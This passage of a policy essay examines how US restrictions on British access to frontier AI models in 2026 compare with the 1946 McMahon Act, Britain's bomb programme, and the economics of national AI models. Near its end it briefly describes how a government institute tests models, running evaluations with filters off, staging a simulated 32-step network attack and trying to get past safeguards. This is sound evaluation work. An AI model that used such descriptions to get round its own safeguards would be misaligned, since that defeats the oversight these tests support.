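Anthropic's next model in the series, Mythos 5.1, went only to American organisations. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, did not receive it. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

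Both sides have confirmed the restriction on the record, but the explanation for it came later and from weaker sources. In the last full week of September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the American government had tested them. Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek summary of the article, attributes this to a person with knowledge of the matter and a senior administration official, both unnamed. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The accounts of at least three people in or close to the two governments are fairly good evidence that the request was made. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and no one has published a written version of the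 request.

The senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But the institute's staff had helped test Fable 5 in the weeks before the June launch, and Anthropic had never excluded them before, which is hard to reconcile with such a policy. American testers may have received the earlier models first too, in which case only the wait was new, but the public evidence doesn't show who went first.

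It is also uncertain whether the request caused the gap. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents it as the cause, but Mint says only that Anthropic appeared to have complied. None of the reports dates the request. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said it was coordinating with the American government to widen access to domestic and international partners. It had used nearly the same words about Mythos 5 on 30 June, so the company may have been following a standing arrangement for its most dangerous models, with the request about Britain as one part of it.

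On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give the institute early access. Reuters repeated the report the next day, in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but could not get a response from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. LBC attributes the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The reversal is less well sourced than the request, because every account of it relies on the Telegraph. Neither Reuters nor LBC mentions whether British testers then received Mythos 5.1.

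Britain has since spent more on the institute without gaining any firmer right to see models. Before its October budget, the government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Testing remains voluntary for the companies. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that he would make control of AI the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which covers the hearing, puts the American testing centre's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's. If that centre has to finish its review before Britain can start, its small budget may determine how long Britain waits.

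### The two episodes beside 1946

The McMahon Act, the June directive and the September request differ in almost every respect that matters to an ally:

| | McMahon Act, 1946 | June directive, 2026 | September request, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Act of Congress | Letter from the commerce secretary under an existing law | Request from a White House office |
| What Britain lost | Knowledge of plants and weapons | Use of two running models | A chance to test new models before release |
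| Cost to American sellers | Almost none | Two products off the market, at home and abroad | Little or nothing in sales |
| Foreign staff | Americans risked prison for sharing restricted data with foreign colleagues | Anthropic's own foreign employees needed a licence to use its models | No reported effect |
| Duration | About twelve years for weapon design | 18 days | About two and a half weeks between the press reports; start date unknown |
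| What a repeat would take | Nothing, as the ban stood until Congress changed it | Another letter | Another request |

British scientists kept their wartime knowledge in 1946, but a customer who rents access to a running model keeps none of it, so the June order immediately took away even what the customer already had. That loss was easy to reverse. When Anthropic switched Fable 5 back on, the company in Leeds recovered exactly what it had lost, whereas Britain could not recover the years its engineers had spent rediscovering American methods. The company could also use older models and rival products in the meantime, because they stayed on sale.

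Testers want to find faults before release, while the developer can still fix them or delay the launch. Access after release is much less useful for this. A few weeks' delay can therefore remove most of a test's value to the AI Security Institute, even though it matters very little to an ordinary user. By this measure, the September request did more harm than how briefly it lasted would suggest.

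The ban's length also looks different when compared with the time between models. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and by 9 September reporters were writing about its successor. The June directive lasted 18 days, about a fifth of that interval. This was far less damaging than twelve years without weapon designs, during which the United States went from fission to hydrogen bombs. But a ban of only three months could make an ally miss an entire model generation.

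The McMahon Act separated American engineers from former colleagues abroad, whereas Lutnick's letter applied to foreign staff inside Anthropic. A British researcher at the company's offices in the United States could not lawfully use a model that she might have helped to build. An American developer that employs many foreigners cannot easily work under a rule that bars them all from its models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a customer might also break such a rule if a foreign employee reached the model indirectly, through a sales platform or a coding tool. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 controls on 26 June, before he lifted them for foreign customers.

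### Whether the quick reversals make 1946 a poor guide

The McMahon Act precedent fails to transfer in one respect, because the Act cost American businesses almost nothing, while the June directive hurt Americans immediately. Anthropic had to recall a product that it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, a customer sued, and members of Congress from both parties demanded an explanation within a week. British users benefited from this pressure, although none of those involved was acting on Britain's behalf.

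That explanation fits September much less well. Withholding a model from a foreign testing agency costs a developer no sales, and American organisations already had Mythos 5.1, so American customers had no reason to complain. If the Telegraph is right, British lobbying achieved the reversal. That would be a much better result than Attlee got in 1946, when he failed to move Truman by telegram. But the administration was also changing its general approach at the time. On 9 October, two days before the report, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents, and Reuters read the change on British testing as part of a softer stance on international safety work. The administration may already have been moving towards the reversal when Narayan lobbied for it.

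Another problem with relying on June is that the domestic opposition that helped to end the order might not form next time. The order hurt Americans largely because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, a technical limitation that a company can remove by verifying its customers' identity. Greenberg Traurig was already telling AI developers and their customers to consider controls based on nationality. The government can also avoid the difficulty by naming the organisations that may have a model, as Lutnick did on 26 June. Mythos 5.1 reached its users in much the same way, with American organisations served first and everyone else waiting. A future restriction of this kind would do most of its harm abroad.

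### Whether access is less secure than in 1946

The opposite view is that allies are now worse off, because officials can cut them off without a new act of Congress. Lutnick relied on an existing statute, and his letter took effect the day it arrived. The September request needed no legal authority. That makes it harder to fight than the directive was, because a customer cannot ask a court to strike down a request that a company has chosen to follow. The companies had little freedom to refuse, since, as Enikos relates, they had to either disappoint the British institute or risk displeasing the White House.

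This view is right about how easily access can stop, but it overstates how safe the older arrangement was. Truman's administration was already refusing British requests before Congress passed the McMahon Act, so the executive could start a cutoff on its own then too. The Act made that refusal hard to reverse, whereas Lutnick could reverse his decision in 18 days because no law required him to keep foreigners out.

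Access to American models is therefore easier to interrupt and to restore than British access to atomic information was under the later amendments to the McMahon Act. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the legal basis for orders like the one in June but would not require them, so an administration could still restore access. A law that prohibited foreign access to certain models would be much closer to the original McMahon Act of 1946, because a friendly president could not lift the ban alone.

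The June settlement may have made interruptions more likely in the meantime. Anthropic promised American evaluators expanded access before broad release, and three months later the White House asked that British testers wait until the American review finished. No document links the promise to the request, but a government that has been promised early access to a company's models can easily ask for that access to be exclusive for a while.

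A junior partner should plan for gaps in access of uncertain length, which may come with little warning and for reasons unrelated to that partner. Attlee's government had good reason to build its own bomb because its exclusion was indefinite. A state that loses the best model for three weeks may need only a standing contract with a second supplier.

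## Britain's independent bomb and national frontier models

Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952, and in July 1958 the United States agreed to share weapon designs with it again. The United States changed its position when it needed its allies, and the British bomb mainly affected how much Britain then received. The precedent therefore looks less reliable than the dates might suggest for a government that has just lost access to an American AI model and hopes to regain it by building its own model.

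### The decision of January 1947

Attlee's ministers had started moving towards a bomb before the McMahon Act was passed in 1946. In August 1945 Attlee told GEN 75, his committee of ministers on atomic energy, that Britain could answer a nuclear attack on London only by striking another great city in return. In December the committee authorised a reactor at Windscale to make plutonium, according to the British Academy's *Chronology*. When the Act cut off American nuclear cooperation, it strengthened a case for a British bomb that ministers had already largely accepted.

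Ministers argued most sharply about money. On 25 October 1946 GEN 75 considered a uranium enrichment plant that would cost £30–40 million over five years. Hugh Dalton, the chancellor, and Stafford Cripps, the president of the Board of Trade, said that a recovering economy could not afford it. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, won the argument by saying "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it". This famous wording is not certain, since *What's the Context?* (2022), a post on the British government's history blog, traces it to Michael Perrin, a former atomic energy official who quoted Bevin on the BBC in 1982.

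Attlee and five other ministers, not including Dalton or Cripps, took the formal decision on 8 January 1947, at the only meeting of a committee called GEN 163. Bevin told the meeting that Britain could not accept an American monopoly, a more measured version of the Union Jack remark. Ministers also wanted a bomb because NATO was still more than two years away, leaving Britain with no treaty promise of American protection, and because they hoped that atomic research would help industry to recover. Attlee had not given up on American cooperation, but in a November 1946 message to Bevin, quoted in *What's the Context?*, he insisted that Britain could manage without the Americans and would do so if necessary.

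Most of these aims did not depend on how Washington responded. A British bomb would deter the Soviet Union and end the American monopoly within the West even if Congress never changed the law.

### From the first test to the 1958 agreement

The first British bomb exploded off north-west Australia on 3 October 1952. Twenty-nine days later the United States tested a 10.4-megaton hydrogen device, hundreds of times as powerful as the British bomb. Britain had caught up with the American technology of 1945 just as the Americans moved on to hydrogen weapons. When Congress rewrote the atomic energy law in 1954, it still withheld weapon design information from Britain.

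Churchill's Cabinet approved a British hydrogen bomb in July 1954. The Chiefs of Staff had told ministers that with such a weapon Britain could "be on terms with the United States and Russia". The first attempt, over the Pacific in May 1957, yielded 300 kilotons against a target of one megaton. A test on 8 November 1957 reached 1.8 megatons, and another in April 1958 drew most of its energy from fusion.

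Meanwhile, Britain's relations with Washington had broken down and recovered. In the autumn of 1956, Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt after President Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company. They had not consulted Eisenhower, who pressed them to accept a ceasefire. Anthony Eden resigned as prime minister in January 1957. His successor, Harold Macmillan, had served with Eisenhower in North Africa during the war and quickly began repairing the relationship, as Loayza describes.

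On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. Less than two weeks later Macmillan proposed an early meeting with Eisenhower. In *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, he argued that the free world had to organise as a whole against communism, and did not mention British weapons. The two leaders met in Washington from 23 to 25 October. In the American Presidency Project's *Declaration of Common Purpose* (1957), they called national self-sufficiency out of date, and Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act so that scientists from Britain and "other friendly countries" could work with Americans.

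Congress passed the amendment the following summer, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. The agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), gave Britain most of what it had lacked since the war. Each government would share classified weapons information when it judged that the other needed it to improve its designs. Britain could also buy a complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine and enough enriched uranium to fuel it for ten years. Neither country could transfer a finished weapon, and Britain could not share American material with a third country without Washington's permission.

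### How much the bomb contributed

Eisenhower made his promise two weeks before the first British test to reach a megaton, so that test's success cannot explain the promise. He may have believed that Britain was further ahead than it was. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, argues that none of the four tests in 1957 was a true hydrogen bomb, that they were partly meant to impress the Americans, and that the bluff worked remarkably well. The article concedes that official secrecy may have caused errors in its account, and later accounts generally treat the November test as a genuine success. But the argument is plausible for the May test, the only one of the two described above that Eisenhower could have known about when he met Macmillan.

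American records from that month point more towards concern about the alliance. On 22 October John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told Eisenhower that the alliances were approaching "a somewhat precarious state". The allies felt increasingly dependent on nuclear weapons but remote from decisions about them. The US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records Dulles and Eisenhower agreeing to seek new legislation as part of a wider set of proposals, including a NATO stockpile of atomic weapons. Eisenhower wondered about stressing that the United States and Britain were the only allies producing atomic weapons. Dulles advised against making too much of this, because he wanted measures they could extend to the whole alliance. The released text contains nothing about the quality of British bombs, though about ten lines remain classified and could change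 this reading.

Britain's bomb mattered more when the US Congress decided which allies would benefit from American nuclear cooperation. *Public Law 85-479* (1958) let the president sell non-nuclear weapon parts, or nuclear material for weapons, only to a nation that had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Other allies could receive parts of weapon systems for training, provided these would not contribute significantly to their ability to design a bomb. The committee that drafted the law explained that a nation had to be able to make several types of weapon in its own laboratories and factories, and that testing a few would not be enough. Only Britain qualified, and the preamble to the Mutual Defence Agreement records that Britain and the United States had both made substantial progress.

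France is close to a control case. It tested a bomb in February 1960, and in 1961 the US administration put a proposed cooperation agreement with France before Congress. The congressional hearing record describes the agreement as similar to those with West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey, Greece and Italy, none of which had a bomb. Testing a bomb was therefore not enough to get an ally the terms Britain got. The comparison cannot separate French inexperience from American distrust of Charles de Gaulle, because a single year of testing would probably have failed the committee's standard anyway.

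Sputnik and the strain on the alliance best explain why Washington acted in late 1957. Britain might have waited years longer without Sputnik, even with the same bomb. Its weapons programme best explains why it received much more than anyone else, since without the bomb it would probably have got the same agreement as the Netherlands.

### A seat at the test-ban talks

British governments also wanted the bomb for influence over arms control. The British Academy lists a "seat at the top table" in disarmament talks among their motives, along with prestige and influence on the United States. It adds that British documents rarely explain how the bomb was supposed to give Britain influence on the United States.

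Britain's nuclear weapons gave it a seat at the test-ban negotiations in 1963, since an agreement to stop testing needed the states that were testing. Lord Hailsham negotiated for Britain in Moscow that July with Averell Harriman of the United States and Andrei Gromyko of the Soviet Union. The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty cannot be amended without the votes of all three, which gives Britain a formal veto that Japan and Canada lack.

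It is harder to judge how much Britain changed the outcome. Harriman and Gromyko did most of the bargaining in Moscow. Macmillan had more effect before then, when he repeatedly urged Eisenhower and then John F. Kennedy to seek a ban. After the Soviet Union broke a three-year pause in testing in 1961, the Americans wanted to explode weapons in the atmosphere over Christmas Island, Britain's test site in the Pacific, in exchange for letting Britain test underground in Nevada. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, finds great reluctance in London to resume testing at all, so the Americans had to persuade a doubtful partner whose territory they wanted to use. Some of Macmillan's influence came from Britain's control of a useful test site, which a middle power without a bomb might also have had.

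### Skybolt and Nassau

Only months before the test-ban talks, an American decision showed how dependent Britain's nuclear weapon had become on the United States. In April 1960 the British Cabinet had cancelled Blue Streak, its own long-range missile. In June it approved the purchase of Skybolt, an untested American missile that would be armed with British warheads and launched from a distance by British bombers. Macmillan's government had also let the United States base missile submarines in Scotland. On 11 December 1962 the Kennedy administration announced that it was cancelling Skybolt, which it no longer needed. Britain would be left with warheads and bombers that Soviet defences were increasingly able to stop.

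Macmillan flew to Nassau in the Bahamas a week later and persuaded Kennedy to sell him Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. Britain would build the submarines and warheads, and assign the force to NATO unless British "supreme interests" required otherwise. This was a considerable success for a junior partner, and the missile was better than the one Britain had lost. But Macmillan got it by appealing to the president who, ten days earlier, had cancelled Britain's previous missile for American reasons.

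On New Year's Eve 1962 Edward Heath, one of Macmillan's ministers, said that the affair had exposed "the extent of our dependence on the United States", which might cancel the new arrangement in a serious dispute. Macmillan had already asked for a study of a wholly British alternative. Peter Thorneycroft, the defence minister, doubted that Britain could afford one and dropped the idea about a month later, on 28 January 1963.

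The British government kept control over firing, and no submarine commander could launch without the prime minister's authority. But it could not maintain the force without American missiles. By September 1966 Harold Wilson's ministers were discussing whether American nuclear cooperation would continue if Britain gave up its weapons. Britain was by then keeping the bomb partly to avoid losing the help it received for having it.

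American officials were uneasy about the arrangement because they believed, correctly in the National Security Archive's judgement, that Britain wanted to be able to strike the Soviet Union alone if the United States failed to come to its aid. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, saw a danger that the British would tend to "move in on our independence".

### Independence without American help

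France had also asked for technical assistance, and Dulles and the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, discussed the request in March 1957. According to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between John Foster Dulles and Selwyn Lloyd* (1957), they also considered what they might do to hinder or advance the French programme. France went ahead largely alone. It tested its first bomb in 1960 and its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968, and it built its own bombers, missiles and submarines. De Gaulle refused Polaris when Kennedy offered it to France after Nassau.

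France took eight and a half years to get from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb, while Britain took about five. Britain had completed its own work before its 1958 agreement with the United States, so American help does not explain the difference, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war. Britain's large savings came later, when it could buy missiles that France had to develop.

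In return, France could quarrel with Washington at less risk. De Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's military command in 1966 without fearing that an American president would withhold the next missile. He also stayed out of the test-ban treaty, so France had full control of its weapon but no seat in the negotiation where Britain's weapon gave it the most influence. French independence was not total, since American officials began secretly advising French weapon designers in the 1970s, but that help came after France had shown that it could manage without it. This perhaps supports the build-first plan better than Britain's own history does.

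### Why a national model would buy less influence

A bomb keeps most of its deterrent value when a rival builds a better one. The weapon Britain tested in 1952 could still destroy a city after the American hydrogen test, and Soviet planners had to take it seriously. But once the Soviet Union had built missile defences around Moscow, British ministers worried that Polaris would no longer get through. They chose to upgrade it, and the estimated cost rose from about £170 million in 1974 to £810 million in 1977, partly because of inflation. A deterrent also ages, but Britain could wait a decade or more between major upgrades.

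A model ages much faster than a bomb, because its users compare it with whatever else they can get. AI Frontiers makes the relevant point that a first bomb has binary value, while AI has continuous value. Suppose Canada finishes a model as good as the best American one from a year earlier. Canadian firms will choose it only if it is cheaper, more private or better suited to their work, because they can already buy a stronger one. Each new release by another developer gives them less reason to choose the Canadian model, even though it hasn't changed. Anthropic, for example, had a successor to Mythos 5 within three months.

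Lagging behind the frontier affects influence in Washington most of all. Even in the nuclear case, Britain's influence there depended on how far it was behind the American programme. When Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, seven years after the Americans, it gained very little. By 1958 it had designs and experience that the Americans considered worth seeing. An American official in 2026 would learn little from a national model a year behind the frontier.

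Two other conditions from Britain's case are missing in frontier AI. Britain was the only ally producing atomic weapons in 1957, whereas several middle powers now have national AI developers. Congress also wrote "substantial progress" into law, so building a weapon changed Britain's legal position. No American rule in 2026 gives a country better access to frontier models for having trained one. Under Lutnick's June directive, France fared no better than a country that had never trained a model, despite having a national champion in Mistral.

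It would also be harder to bluff about a national model than about a bomb. Only a few governments could measure a British explosion in the Pacific, and Britain controlled most of what the public learned about it. But anyone with access to a national model can run standard tests on it within days and publish the results.

A sovereign model could still have the effect of Britain's later bombs if it came very close to the frontier or led in a field that American firms or agencies cared about. Few middle powers are spending enough to achieve either.

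### National programmes and their costs

The main national efforts have each drawn on between several hundred million and about two billion dollars. Mistral, a French developer, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, most of it from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Cohere, a Canadian developer, raised $500 million in August 2025. The Canadian government had promised it up to C$240 million in December 2024, mainly for computing capacity. South Korea committed about 530 billion won (nearly $400 million) in 2025 to a competition in which five national teams would build models from scratch. Britain announced up to £500 million that year for a Sovereign AI Unit, mainly to support British AI companies.

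These amounts differ in source and purpose, so they can't be used to rank the four countries. Mistral's money is private investment that its backers expect to recover from sales, while South Korea's is public support for firms that also spend their own money. Britain's fund is spread across many companies, and using it to pay for one national model near the frontier would mean giving up most of its other purposes.

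Spending is also a poor measure of how good the models are. South Korea asked its teams to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the leading global models, but the difficulty of that target depends on the test. If the best model scores 90 out of 100 on an old test that many models nearly complete, a Korean team needs 85.5, which it might reach with a model two years behind. On a new test where the leading score has risen from 10 to 60 in six months, a team that matches the earlier leading score has about one-sixth of what it needs. A better measure is the gap in months, counted from when any model first reached the team's current level. A national programme can improve every year and still fall further behind by that measure.

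Chatham House, the London think tank, names Mistral and Cohere as possible examples of a mixed approach, in which a state supports a national champion and also joins shared projects. But it predicts that even the European Union as a whole "will not become a frontier AI leader".

### One entry compared with five years near the frontier

A rough calculation shows why catching up once is much cheaper than keeping up. Suppose a middle power finishes its first model in January of year one for $1 billion, including staff and compute. The model matches the frontier of twelve months earlier. The government can then stop, or it can finish a new model every January for five years, each twelve months behind the frontier when it appears.

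To stay twelve months behind the leaders, a country would have to increase its spending as fast as they do. If the cost of a frontier model grows by a factor of *g* each year and the country's first model costs $1 billion, five annual models would cost 1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + *g*⁴ billion dollars in total. The starting cost and the growth rates below are assumptions.

| Growth in the cost of each new model | Cost of the fifth model | Five-year total |
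|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| 50 per cent a year | $5.1 billion | $13.2 billion |
| Doubling every year | $16 billion | $31 billion |

If costs double every year, a country that builds five models to stay a year behind the frontier spends $31 billion, just over half of it on the fifth model. A country that stops after the first model spends $1 billion, but its model is five years behind the frontier by the time the fifth would have been due.

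The calculation leaves out revenue, which would reduce the net cost for a company like Mistral that sells its models. It also leaves out the cost of running them. A country could save a lot by further training a foreign open-weight model. If that cut every cost by three-quarters, the largest total would fall from $31 billion to $7.75 billion. But the programme would then depend on foreign developers continuing to publish strong models.

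A government that only wants to maintain the first model's level of capability can spend much less, because developers keep finding ways to reach a given level with less compute. If the cost of reaching that level halved every year, the country could rebuild to the same standard each January for about $1.9 billion in total over the five years. This would keep a dependable system for tax records or translation, but it wouldn't help the country's rank. Britain's bomb provided both protection and standing, whereas a government buying AI has to decide which of them it is paying for.

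### Whether to build, adopt or specialise

The June directive is the best argument for building a national frontier model, because such a model would insure Britain against losing access to American AI. Key's *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* compared the country's dependence on American AI with its dependence on American support for Trident, the successor to Polaris, and warned that allies might now find themselves "locked out of certain technologies entirely".

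A national model's value as insurance depends on which other models remain available. In June a British model would have helped Anthropic's customers only if it had been better than the older and rival models still on sale, which is unlikely for a model a year or more behind. It would be far more useful in a cutoff that covered every American developer, though less so if good open-weight models were still free to download. A government can estimate its need by listing the services it could not suspend for three months and checking which available model could run each one.

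The argument from skills is stronger. Engineers who have trained a large model understand how it fails, and they can judge foreign systems and suppliers' claims better than people who have only bought them. Chatham House advises even states that align closely with a superpower to keep enough domestic expertise to integrate, monitor and evaluate foreign AI. A country can gain much of this experience at lower cost by training models well below the frontier, but a programme that never approaches the frontier may lose its best engineers to firms that work there.

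The third reason is classified work. An intelligence agency may be unwilling to send secret documents to a foreign company's servers, whatever the contract terms. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, which would be enough for many tasks. But it would not know everything the foreign developer had trained into the model, and for targeting or codebreaking a government might reasonably pay for a model whose training it knows in full. A model for these few uses would not need to beat American products on the open market.

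Leicht and Ball (2026), however, argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers should compete to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies, because they can win that race. The economic case is good. A hospital system gains from the best diagnostic model whoever trained it, and $31 billion would pay for a great deal of retraining, software and better records. But the Carnegie Endowment published the study in February 2026, four months before the directive. Adoption also makes the next cutoff more damaging, since a country that has built foreign models into its hospitals has more to lose than one that has only tried them out. Adopting quickly can still make sense, but a country that does so should pay for a fallback out of the savings.

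Specialisation depends on others needing what a state supplies. Chatham House recommends that a state choose one or two parts of the AI supply chain where it is already strong, and trade them for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute. Its standard example is ASML, the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Few countries have anything comparable, and those that do can sell it before they know what it is worth. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for just over $500 million. Chatham House now calls this a major strategic loss, though at the time the sale looked like a vote of confidence in British AI.

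Key also reports practical obstacles to a British programme, above all the high price of energy for data centres. *Europe 2031*, a report she cites by a group of European researchers and investors, argues that a coalition of middle powers that includes Britain is the only plausible way to keep enough leverage. For a single country, the costs above point towards building a modest national capability for work that cannot be interrupted or sent off-site, adopting the best foreign models widely for everything else, and not trying to keep pace with the frontier. South Korea has a better case than Britain for trying to keep pace, because it has its own chipmakers and large technology firms.

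Whatever a country builds, it will still depend on foreign models for some work, and the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement is a useful guide to the terms it should seek. Either government could end the exchange of information only after ten years, and then only at five-year intervals with a year's notice. By contrast, according to Key, Anthropic reportedly had ninety minutes to comply with the June directive. Chatham House recommends that aligned states write down when a partner may suspend access, which would be worth more to most of them than a model of their own. Such a promise would have limits, since the 1958 agreement left each government free to decide that a particular transfer was an unreasonable risk to its own security. An AI agreement would also have to bind the companies that own the models.

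## Technical expertise as something to trade

British scientists had been trading on their technical knowledge since 1943, and building a bomb was one more way to show that it was useful. That knowledge got them into Los Alamos during the war, kept them involved in detecting Soviet tests while the Americans withheld weapon designs, and gave them something to offer when the Americans began sharing designs again in 1958. A government with no frontier AI developer might hope to use technical expertise in the same way. Britain's AI Security Institute is the most serious attempt so far, but its staff need an American company's permission to test most of the important models.

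### The British mission at Los Alamos

British scientists began arriving at Los Alamos in December 1943, four months after the Quebec Agreement. The physicists already there understood fission but knew much less about conventional explosives, which they needed to squeeze a plutonium core evenly from all sides. Britain had people who had spent the war on similar problems. James Tuck had worked on anti-tank charges, and William Penney came from the Admiralty. Los Alamos wanted Geoffrey Taylor, an authority on fluid dynamics, so badly that James Chadwick, who headed the British mission, told London that anything short of kidnapping would be justified. Four members of the mission led research groups.

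Participants disagreed about how much this mattered. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called British assistance "helpful but not vital". Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division, considered the British mission essential to its work and thought the final weapon might have been considerably less efficient without it. The physicist Bruno Rossi said that the plutonium bomb could not have exploded in August 1945 without Tuck. These views are compatible if the British mainly saved the Americans time, which mattered a great deal during the war.

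British advice was worth much less when it came late. Britain and the United States had largely stopped exchanging information in the year before the Quebec Agreement. By the time British experts met the American companies building a uranium enrichment plant, the companies were committed to tight schedules and could not adopt proposals that required major changes.

The Americans admitted British scientists only to the parts of the work where they wanted help. The British worked in most of Los Alamos's divisions, but not in plutonium chemistry or metallurgy. Their usefulness did not preserve Britain's access in 1946, because by then American designers had absorbed the British contribution and no longer faced a wartime deadline. The McMahon Act forced the last of the British mission to leave, but the mission's members took home what they had learned, and one of them, William Penney, led the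 design of the British bomb.

### Detecting the first Soviet test

The Americans still wanted some British help after the Act. According to State Department minutes, when they reopened talks in 1947 they assumed there were considerable areas where cooperation could be "to the mutual benefit". But the Atomic Energy Commission said that its consultations with Britain and Canada excluded weapons, according to *Britain, Canada, U.S. Share Atomic Secrets*, a newspaper report from August 1948.

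The United States and Britain still cooperated on detecting foreign tests, and this helped in 1949. On 3 September an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris on its filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the other 111 (Burr, 2009). Washington warned London that the contaminated air would pass north of Scotland, and special British flights collected more debris. The next routine British flight was not due until 14 September, so without the warning Britain might have missed important evidence. British scientists then confirmed the American finding that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, and Truman announced it on 23 September.

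The Americans could probably have managed without this help. They had detected the debris first, and Los Alamos, the US Navy and a private contractor all analysed samples. Britain's main contribution was a second opinion on a finding that was hard to believe. Three days before Truman's announcement, CIA analysts had repeated their estimate that the first Soviet test would most probably come in mid-1953. Britain also helped because it lay near the path of the debris, which had nothing to do with expertise.

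Cooperation on detection did not lead to cooperation on weapon design, which remained closed for another nine years. Sharing detection work also carried a risk for the Americans. Burr reports that spies at the British Embassy told the Soviet Union how the Americans had detected its test.

### The technical meetings of 1958

Before the Americans changed the law, they wanted to see what the British knew. Penney later recalled that in the autumn of 1957 they invited Britain to explain how far its weapon designs had got, and half-promised to resume collaboration if the work was good. *Questions on the British H-Bomb* (Norris, 1992) quotes this recollection alongside one from Norris Bradbury, then the director of Los Alamos. Bradbury recalled a meeting, possibly that December, where he realised that the British were hinting at something beyond ordinary fission weapons. He asked them to describe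 only the weight, size and outside appearance of their device. From their description he recognised the hydrogen bomb design that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had worked out for the United States, and he hastily asked for a recess.

The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement let Britain and the United States compare weapon designs openly, and they began within weeks. In Washington in late August, the Americans described nine weapons they were making or about to make, including the yield and amount of nuclear material in each. The British presented the weapons they intended to develop. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's report on the meeting, Britain was advanced in both fission and hydrogen weapons, and some of its advances would probably benefit the United States.

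In Albuquerque in mid-September, the Americans handed over blueprints and material specifications for several warheads. The British gave similar information about their own weapons, including a 2,200-pound hydrogen bomb. Britain had tested bombs in which a fission explosion compresses and ignites a separate second stage, and the Americans judged that this work matched their own knowledge of about 1954–55. Britain was therefore three or four years behind on the central idea. On one design, which censors have removed from the report, the Americans judged British knowledge to be level with or slightly ahead of their own in 1956.

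Macmillan gave a more flattering account in his diary, writing that Britain was in some respects further advanced than the Americans, who "thought interchange of information would be all give". Norris suggests that the Americans were interested in a new arrangement of the two stages, with a spherical second stage instead of a cylindrical one. The British had more to learn, having made little effort to ensure that an accidental detonation at one point in the explosive would not set off a nuclear explosion. They also did not seem to know that plutonium from fuel left for a long time in a power reactor could still be used in weapons, which would affect the costs of their civil programme.

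In these meetings, British scientists had to explain their designs to people who had built similar ones, so the bluff that the London Review of Books describes could hardly have worked.

### The condition behind the trade

Expertise could help a junior partner gain access only if the senior partner lacked that knowledge and could not quickly replace it. British scientists met this condition best in 1944, when replacing them would have delayed the Americans during a war. They barely met it in 1949, and in 1958 they met it for a few design ideas, although the Americans led in most of the field. Knowledge alone was never enough, since it took the war to bring the British to Los Alamos and Sputnik to restore cooperation, but it did affect how much they saw once they had access.

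### What the AI Security Institute does

The British government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and gave it its present name in February 2025. It has no power to demand a model. Its arrangements with developers are voluntary, though its director, Henry de Zoete, calls them "long-standing" in a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, Reid (2026) describes the institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models. The Associated Press's comparison of the institute with its American counterpart implies a budget of about $80 million a year before the October increase.

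Its staff try to test a model before release. In some tests, the developer's filters against dangerous requests are off so the testers can measure everything the model can do. They run each task many times because a model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

One of the institute's tasks is a simulated 32-step attack on a network. Breaking the attack into steps shows progress that a pass-or-fail result would hide. If one model reaches step 10 and its successor reaches step 20, neither has taken over the network, but the developer has learned that the newer model needs stronger safeguards and that a later one may finish the attack.

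The institute also tests safeguards, as it did for Fable 5 before its June launch. In these tests, the filters stay on and the testers try to get past them.

### The runs of July 2026

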